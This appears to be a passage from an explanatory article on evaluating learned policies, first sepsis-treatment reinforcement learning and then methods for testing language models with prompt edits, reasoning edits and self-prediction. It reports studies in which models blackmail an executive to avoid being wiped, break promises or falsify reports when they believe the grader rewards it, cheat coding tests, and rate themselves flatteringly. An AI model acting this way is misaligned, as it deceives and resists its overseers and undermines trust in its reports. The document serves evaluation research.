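The recommendations also depended on arbitrary details. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements into 100 groups, using a standard method that starts from random positions, and then learned a policy. They repeated the process four times with new starting positions. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Some of the disagreements may be between doses that work equally well, but a doctor couldn't tell which.

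The value estimates were no more reliable. About 21% of the patients died, so the average reward was 58. The study discounted rewards by 5% per step, which reduces 58 to about 30 over an average stay of 13 steps. If nobody had died, the value would have been about 50. The outcome model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require that no patients die and that stays be about half as long.

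Ordinary importance weighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Self-normalized weighting gave believable values but could not clearly separate the learned policy from the doctors' policy, random treatment or no treatment. A doubly robust version slightly favored the learned policy, but it relied partly on the overoptimistic model. Without the model, the advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone appeared best.

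These estimates used very little of the data. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. The effective sample size cannot be higher than that. These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

### Why "never treat" can score well

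This invented example shows how a dangerous policy can get a good score. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and its doctors leave some of the mild cases untreated.

| | Patients | Left untreated | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 700 | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| Severe | 300 | 0 | 40% | 80% |

Under the doctors' policy, 15.5% of patients die. If nobody got treatment, 27.5% would die. But an importance-weighted estimate for "never treat" can use only the 200 untreated patients, 5% of whom died. With self-normalized weights, the estimate is therefore 5%, so never treating looks about three times as safe as the doctors' policy.

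Recording severity does not solve this, because there are no untreated severe cases to give more weight to. Suppose the doctors had left three severe patients untreated. If the records include severity, each of the three gets a weight of 100. The estimate is right on average but depends almost entirely on what happened to those three people. If the records omit severity, it is a hidden confounder, so the three get no more weight than anyone else and the estimate is about 6%.

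Some studies use a simpler check, which fails for a related reason. It compares patients' death rates with the gap between the dose they received and the dose the policy recommends. If deaths are lowest where the gap is zero, the policy seems right. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their learned policy, but also for random doses and for no treatment. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses given, so a large gap usually meant the patient had received a very large dose, which doctors give to the sickest patients.

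### The developers' reply

Other critics, Jeter and colleagues, reported in 2019 that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the estimate for no drugs covers only the healthiest patients, so it cannot be compared with the estimates for the other policies. They argued that the AI Clinician's score did not have this problem, since the AI Clinician recommends higher vasopressor doses than doctors give on average.

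The first point is correct, but it means that the evaluation method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care, and the case for the AI Clinician relied on the same kind of method. The second point shows that the AI Clinician's policy doesn't amount to giving no treatment. It doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were typical, and in a similar experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the matching patients were atypical.

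Komorowski and colleagues also said they had excluded rare actions. In 513 of the 750 situations, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That is reasonable support for a single decision, but much weaker support for a sequence of decisions. If doctors take each recommended action 5% of the time, they take three in a row once in 8,000 times.

As another check, they simulated patients with the learned model. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. But the simulation followed the doctors' policy, so it tested the model on the decisions with the most data. The model could pass this test and still be badly wrong about decisions that doctors rarely make.

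They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to recommend doses for real patients.

### Checking the advice against patients' notes

Ji and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the rebuilt system's advice with what had happened to individual patients. They picked out situations where the system advised far more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave. In one, doctors most often gave 30 milliliters of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors, while the system recommended 848 milliliters and a vasopressor. This situation appeared 632 times in the training data, and doctors took the recommended action only six times.

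One patient in this situation was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. According to her notes, she had signs of fluid in her lungs, which the recommended treatment would probably have made worse. In most of the simulated continuations, she left intensive care while still on vasopressors. Doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs first and then continue to monitor the patient.

Another patient died, although the model predicted survival in all five simulations. According to the notes, this patient had advanced lung cancer. The model's inputs, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment, would not reveal a tumor. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but clinicians can use them to learn what to look for.

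Decisions to stop treatment can also mislead a model. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained a policy that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. One reason is that families sometimes decide, after talking to the doctors, to end life support. The training data did not include these decisions, so a model may treat the lack of vasopressors as a cause of death. This error makes treatment look better than it is, whereas missing information about severity makes it look worse. The AI Clinician's code tries to exclude such patients by leaving out those who had been taken off vasopressors and died within a day of the end of their records.

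### An effective sample of three

Small effective samples remain a problem in more recent work. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy on 2,531 intensive-care admissions. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion. The paper evaluated the policy with a learned value function and with self-normalized importance weighting. Higher values are better, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

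| Method | Doctors' policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value function | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) |
| Importance weighting | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) |

The learned policy ranks above the doctors under the first method but below them under the second. The second method's estimate for the learned policy has an effective sample size of 3.33 admissions, so it provides almost no information about that policy.

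The first method's narrow intervals are misleading too. The doctors' policy produced the records, so its value is close to the average recorded outcome. Across five subsets of the data, importance-weighted estimates of this value stayed between 0.27 and 0.30, while the learned value function's estimates ranged from −0.57 to 0.44. The value function's errors on the doctors' policy, the only one the researchers could check, were therefore larger than the learned policy's supposed advantage.

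In records from a second hospital, both methods favored the learned policy, but the effective sample size was only 8 of 274 admissions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy might help doctors but needs further off-policy evaluation.

### Counting hazardous recommendations

The AI Clinician's developers next asked an easier question, which was how often it gives advice that experts consider dangerous. In Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, they and safety engineers defined four hazards:

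- giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure who also seems to have too little fluid in the circulation
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already received a great deal

They then checked what the policy recommended at 984,269 recorded decision points. This doesn't require overlap or importance weights, because the policy's recommendation can be computed for any recorded situation. Doctors had made one of the four hazardous choices at 21,489 of these points (about 2.2%), and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, and on the third in the list the difference was not statistically significant.

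They also retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. The new version still made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, because a penalty discourages a choice but doesn't rule it out. A fixed rule that blocked each dose in the situations where it was hazardous would have reduced that number to zero.

The counts are a limited measure of safety. Some of the doctors' choices may have had good reasons that the records leave out, such as a brain injury that called for high blood pressure. The four hazards cover only obvious mistakes with two drugs. The records also contain only situations that arose under the doctors' care, and patients treated by the AI Clinician might end up in others.

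The study still used off-policy evaluation to show that the safer version worked well. It estimated values of 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original system and 90 for the safer one. On the 2018 scale, these values would mean that half of the doctors' patients died and that almost every patient survived under the original system. But only about a fifth of the septic patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sample, from the same database, had died. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that the penalty reduced performance only slightly.

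### Doctors facing unsafe advice

A doctor would normally decide whether to follow the system's advice, so safety also depends on whether doctors notice bad recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this in a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six patients and received unsafe advice for two of them. The researchers had written all the advice, but the doctors believed it came from an AI system.

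The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The figure was 92% when cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion were included. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. When the nurse argued for following unsafe advice, doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time.

These results probably overstate the protection that doctors provide. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge could make doctors seem better at stopping bad advice, and the doctors were under no time pressure. A third of the advice was unsafe, whereas a doctor who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations may pay less attention to the next one. The study also could not test harmful advice that looks reasonable, which is the main worry with a policy learned from misleading records. Doctors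 with the same incomplete information may not be able to spot such advice.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. In the OVISS study, published in 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a policy to decide only when to add vasopressin. A policy that chooses between starting a drug now and waiting should match doctors' decisions far more often than one that chooses among 25 options every four hours.

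The learned rule started vasopressin earlier than doctors did, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 14,000 patients and estimated that following the rule would multiply the odds of death by 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 33% of patients would otherwise die, following the rule would reduce that to about 28.5%.

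Murray and colleagues praise the study for testing the rule on three outside datasets, but they doubt that the benefit is so large. In pooled randomized trials, vasopressin and similar drugs lowered the risk of death by a factor of 0.95. That would reduce a 33% risk of death only to about 31.4%, and the results are also compatible with no benefit. The trials compared giving the drug with not giving it, so better timing could in principle reduce deaths further.

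Hidden confounders could account for the difference. The records lacked important information about antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A hospital that does both quickly may also start vasopressin early. Murray and colleagues cite an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor could explain the whole benefit if it changed both the chance of getting vasopressin and the chance of dying by a factor of 1.46. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of that size.

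They also criticize the study's simple comparison rules, one of which waited to start vasopressin until the norepinephrine dose reached 0.7 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Guidelines mention starting vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.5, so a learned rule could beat that rule just by starting at a more usual time. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, took OVISS as evidence for starting earlier, but not as evidence that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians.

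Other observational evidence complicates the case for starting vasopressin earlier. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes an analysis in which patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses were much more likely to die. But after adjustment for severity, how long after the onset of shock they started it made no significant difference to mortality. Patients who need a lot of norepinephrine are sicker, so their higher death rate does not show that waiting harmed them.

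### The VASSPR trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a randomized trial that compares two thresholds for starting vasopressin. At 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, the standard order is for nurses to start vasopressin when norepinephrine or its equivalent reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Each hospital began with a randomly assigned threshold and switched thresholds every month. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

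Enrollment was due to end in July 2025. The protocol came out that November without results, and none appear to have been published since.

VASSPR tests the main clinical suggestion from OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives. It does not test the learned rule, which uses 14 measurements instead of one. If the lower threshold saves lives, doctors could adopt it without AI, and it would still be unclear whether tailoring the decision to each patient adds any benefit.

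A finding of no difference would also be hard to interpret. Doctors can ignore the assigned threshold, which makes the two groups more alike. The trial's planned size gives it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%. By the same calculation, it would have roughly a two in three chance of detecting a fall to 28.5%, the size that OVISS suggests, and about a one in seven chance for a fall to 31.4%. A smaller pilot at the Cleveland Clinic also randomizes early against standard timing. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists it with about 300 planned patients.

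The VASSPR records could still help judge learned rules, because each patient had a known, equal chance of being assigned either threshold. Suppose a rule chooses the lower threshold for some patients and the higher one for others, depending on their condition. About half of the patients would have been assigned the threshold the rule chooses, and each of them would get a weight of 2. An estimate of the death rate under the rule would then use roughly a thousand patients instead of 25, and hidden differences between patients would not bias it.

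## Testing language models by changing the prompt or the transcript

The developer of a language model can repeat the same case as often as they like, which a hospital cannot do. In counterfactual probing, a tester changes one feature of the model's input, generates many responses to each version and compares how often some behavior occurs. This shows how the change affects the rate of the behavior, but not what the model would have said on one particular occasion.

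The rates are noisy. Suppose a model goes along with a dubious request in 15 of 30 responses, and in 20 of 30 after an edit. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and there are $n$ responses on each side, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 30 responses on each side and rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the 17-point increase. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 800 responses on each side. Rare behavior is even harder to detect, since something that happens once in 1,000 responses will be missing from 97% of batches of 30.

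### Any edit can change the answer

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 919 medical questions, each describing a patient. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference of about seven questions. The 14.9% figure on its own is therefore weak evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

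One paper recommends comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one, such as a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. When it applied this comparison to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. At the usual 5% false-positive rate, chance alone could produce about six. With the same comparison, the paper still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

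Counting changed answers can also miss an effect. A change of gender might alter as many answers as a paraphrase does, but push them all in the same direction rather than in random ones. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of the change.

An edit that changes a model's output clearly more than a paraphrase does may still have worked for an unintended reason. For example, there are many ways to change a patient's gender in a text, and each also changes the wording and how the model interprets other sentences. One remedy is to make the same change in several ways and check whether the effect persists.

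### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of investigation. Their system, developed at Anthropic and its fellowship program, is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
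2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows that behavior.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate changes.
4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

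In one case, a user asked Google's model Gemma 3 to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. So `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The agent tried several edits:

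| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |

The names seem to cause the mistake, which is common when they suggest limits and almost absent otherwise. Using several pairs of names makes it less likely that a quirk of one pair explains the result. The comment may have helped slightly or not at all, since a 14-point drop is within the noise.

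The cause of a model's choice is often hard to guess from what the model writes. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit, but when the show was moved to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured outcomes of the edits rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as changing the behavior if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as making no difference if it moves by at most 15. They also remove edits that changed several things at once (about a tenth of those they checked) and edits whose effects another agent could not reproduce.

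### Reading the model's activations

Thousands of measured outcomes made it possible to test whether tools that look inside a model help explain its behavior. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also query a tool up to five times about the model's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes descriptions of them, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into features with short labels.

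The score below is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that worked than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. They didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse. Another model spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for the tools, but this made no difference.

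The predictor did use the tools' output, but the good and bad effects roughly canceled out. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and the model looked up a channel called "xqc", though the user hadn't named one. The model had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

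The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behavior, but both were already visible in the transcript. The descriptions stated the causal connection between the feature and the behavior for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behavior.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where an investigator had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. This training tends to leave traces in the activations that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt.

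The tools could still be useful in harder cases. In Anthropic's blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Developers' safety reports cover more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may show up more distinctly in the activations. In these reports, developers also often use the tools to find out what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something, rather than what would have happened under another prompt.

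In a comment included in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers adds that the test uses only cases that prompt edits can settle, although the tools could be most useful where edits don't work. For example, a model might avoid seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test, without ever saying so. A tester would want to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model still behaves well, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone.

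These are reasons to expect that the tools might help, not evidence that they do. A statement about what a model believed often implies a claim about what it would have done if it had believed something else. For example, if a developer says that a model bypassed a restriction because it thought it was allowed to, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought it wasn't allowed to bypass it. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should be treated as only suggestive for now.

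### Training models to predict the effects of edits

The measured outcomes also served as training data. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were each trained on roughly 40,000 questions that showed the model one of its own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change its behavior. After training, both models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts.

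Both models also got better at recognizing when a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, a task they hadn't trained on. But the larger model still missed most of these cases. When the hint was the user's own opinion, it recognized only 11% of the cases in which removing the hint would have changed its answer.

The training doesn't seem to give models special knowledge of themselves. Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size were each trained on data about their own behavior and on data about the other's, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as it predicted its own. For now, anyone with access to a model can get a more reliable answer by running the edited prompt.

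### Text the model would not have written

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a tester can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue. The model has no memory apart from the text, so it continues from an inserted sentence exactly as if it had written it itself. But it might almost never write that sentence at that point. The test then shows how the model behaves in a situation it would rarely reach, and that behavior may have little to do with how its usual reasoning affects its actions.

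In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested language models in an invented scenario where the model manages a company's email. The model learns from the emails that an executive is about to wipe and replace it, and that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails him.

The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from blackmailing the executive, such as "But is that ethical?" They wrote some by hand, took some from other models' reasoning, and took others from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For comparison, they also used resampling, in which they had the model generate many possible next sentences at that point and chose one that expressed the intended idea. The first three kinds of sentence had little effect on how often the model blackmailed the executive. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases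 eliminated the blackmail.

The immediate effects were more alike, with the model changing its plan straight after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the resampled ones. It may often have changed its plan after a handwritten sentence and then gone back to the original. A tester who tried only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that ethical doubts make no difference to the model's decision.

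When researchers remove a sentence, the model may express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, and what the model did when the idea was completely absent. They tested four models, using 20 blackmail cases from each model and 100 continuations from each sentence.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds, and their absence barely affected what the model did. Statements that formed a plan had a larger effect. The researchers suggest that the talk of survival was more a rationalization than a cause of the blackmail.

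They don't consider this definitive, since a motive could affect the model without appearing in its reasoning. The emails about the wipe also stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of writing about survival, not of being under threat. And the continuations in which an idea never came back may differ from the rest in other ways too.

In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint favoring a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The researchers picked 40 cases in which it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted the start of its reasoning under the same question without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small steps in the reasoning, so a tester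 who deleted a single sentence would probably have missed most of its influence.

### Starting partway through a transcript

Serious misbehavior can be too rare for a tester to wait for it. Some tests therefore start a model partway through a transcript in which the assistant has already begun to misbehave, and check whether the model continues. The model usually did not write that transcript. If it detects this, it might stop for that reason, even though it would have continued misbehavior it had started itself. The test would then make the model look safer than it is.

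Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models after such tests whether they had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" for 88% of the misaligned transcripts. This may partly reflect a reluctance to admit bad behavior. Checking this would have required seriously misaligned transcripts that the model really had written, which are hard to get.

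The researchers ran a better-controlled test on harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They found which option a model consistently preferred, then inserted text, written as if by the model, that argued for the other. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text went, and never disowned text it had written. For two of the three kinds of insertion, in at least a quarter of trials it went back to its usual preference but then said the inserted text was its own. So a tester can't rule out the problem just by asking the model whether it wrote the text.

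Whether a model says it wrote a text can also depend on irrelevant clues. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text. GPT-5.2 was more likely to say it had written a coding transcript if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

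A transcript that a model didn't write may affect it even if it never identifies the text as foreign. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared five chat models on answers that each had written to the same 20 questions. It measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters.

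Wang and colleagues did not measure misbehavior, so their results don't show that borrowed transcripts make models act better or worse. The results do mean that a model is in a measurably different state when it continues someone else's text. Wang and colleagues recommend making inserted text more realistic, and reporting separately how often a model recognizes that the text was inserted and how often it departs from the course the text set.

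### Giving a model different beliefs about its grader

Some features are hard to change by editing text. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the model predicts that the grader will reward what the developers want.

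A model told in its prompt that the grader wants something else might not believe it, or might recognize a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents. These documents, such as news articles and internal memos, described what the grader and other parties preferred. They never described how AI models behave, since the models might then have imitated that behavior.

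Changing only a model's belief about the grader gave ambiguous results. A model that starts using a certain coding style after learning that the grader likes it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

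Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from one training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
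|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, which noise can't explain with about 300 responses in each condition. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, which gave models a reason to falsify a report. These results are good evidence that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

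To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, but the method is still not fully validated. In another check, a model trained to cheat on coding tests responded much more strongly than the original model to the grader's supposed preferences in coding style, with an average gap of 86 points rather than 33.

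The results describe retrained copies, and the retraining may have changed more than the intended beliefs. In the early version, training on either set of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because both sets mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two copies removes effects that they share, but the researchers did not check broadly for other changes, and they studied only one training run. If the method finds no gap in a future model, the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

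### Finding the right edit

All of these tests depend on someone thinking of the right change, such as the sea-themed wording that exposed the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. An automated investigator can try more changes than a person, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A prompt with 20 features that can each be present or absent has 1,048,576 versions, and sampling 30 responses to each would mean about 31 million responses.

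Changing one feature at a time takes far fewer tests than changing combinations, but it can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same behavior. Suppose a model leaks a password if the user claims to be an administrator or if the request sounds urgent. When a prompt contains both, the model still leaks the password after either one is removed, so a tester who tries only single edits will conclude that neither matters.

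The behavior also has to be common enough to measure. CHIVE investigates only behavior that appears in at least 30% of responses, because results for much rarer behavior would be too noisy. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 responses, a tester would need about 100,000 responses to each version of the prompt to expect ten cases from the original prompt.

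## Asking a model what it would do

Some situations are too long, expensive or dangerous to test. A developer could instead describe the situation to the model and ask what it would do, much as a survey asks people whether they would report a colleague's fraud. Asking costs almost nothing, but the answer is useful only if it matches what the model would do. Researchers therefore compare such answers with the model's behavior in situations they can test.

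### Models trained to predict themselves

Early results were encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of the response would be or whether they would pick the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt to check the answer.

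After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted what it would do 48.5% of the time on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o, a stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's behavior only 31.8% of the time after training on the same number of examples of it. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). Each model seemed to have some information about itself that the examples did not contain. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out its response and then answer the question about that response.

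The advantage was limited to short, simple responses. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better (76.5%) than Llama itself (74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two models are different, without any introspection.

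These predictions had little practical use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone can find the second character by running the prompt. A developer would rather know how often a model does something across many situations.

### Is the answer about the model?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this kind of self-knowledge with nine evaluations of behavior such as discrimination, lying under pressure, cheating for points and misuse of tools. Six of the twelve model entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning switched off and with a little reasoning.

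Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a behavior under several conditions. In one evaluation, the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then insists on a different option. The conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. A model might do this on 10% of physics questions and 40% of law questions. Blandfort and Pawar had the models predict such rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, because its predictions don't indicate where the behavior is more common.

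| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its own measured rates under other conditions, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| The same measured rates, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
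| The exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The 0.24 doesn't by itself show even modest self-knowledge, because a model could reach it just by knowing that AI assistants tend to give way more often on law than on physics. If the model were using knowledge of itself, its predictions should get worse when the question asks about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". They were slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

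The average of other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35. This comparison is a little unfair because averaging cancels out some errors. When each model's answers were compared individually, their correlation averaged 0.27 with that model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, so they described other models almost as well as the model that gave them.

The most accurate predictor uses the other models' measured behavior, without asking any model what it would do. Its score of 0.53 shows how much of the behavior is common to all the models. But it can't replace self-reports in a situation that is impossible to test, because the other models would have to be tested there too.

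On the knowledge test, there was little to know about any individual model, which might explain the poor results there. All the models find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. That share was about 76% on the discrimination evaluation, yet the questions about "you" and about agents in general both scored 0.26. The share was highest, at about 97%, for a simulated airline agent that could break company policy. The models saw only the start of those long conversations, so their predictions may have been poor partly because conversations are hard to forecast.

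After Blandfort and Pawar adjusted for what other models did, a model's predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behavior. This could reflect some self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar don't count it as evidence of that, because a model could also predict this well by reading the items carefully.

Testing the model on similar situations did not reliably predict its behavior in the original tests. When another model wrote new scenarios from the descriptions, the average correlation between behavior in the new scenarios and the original tests was only 0.14. The correlation was 0.56 for one set of scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, compared with 0.19 for asking the model directly.

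### Flattering answers

The word "you" did change the answers, mostly by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models rated themselves higher than agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned.

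One explanation is that models tend to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and a question about agents in general with an estimate of frequency. In one comparison, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero. On the tool-misuse evaluation, every model predicted zero under every condition, which was too low by 42 points on average.

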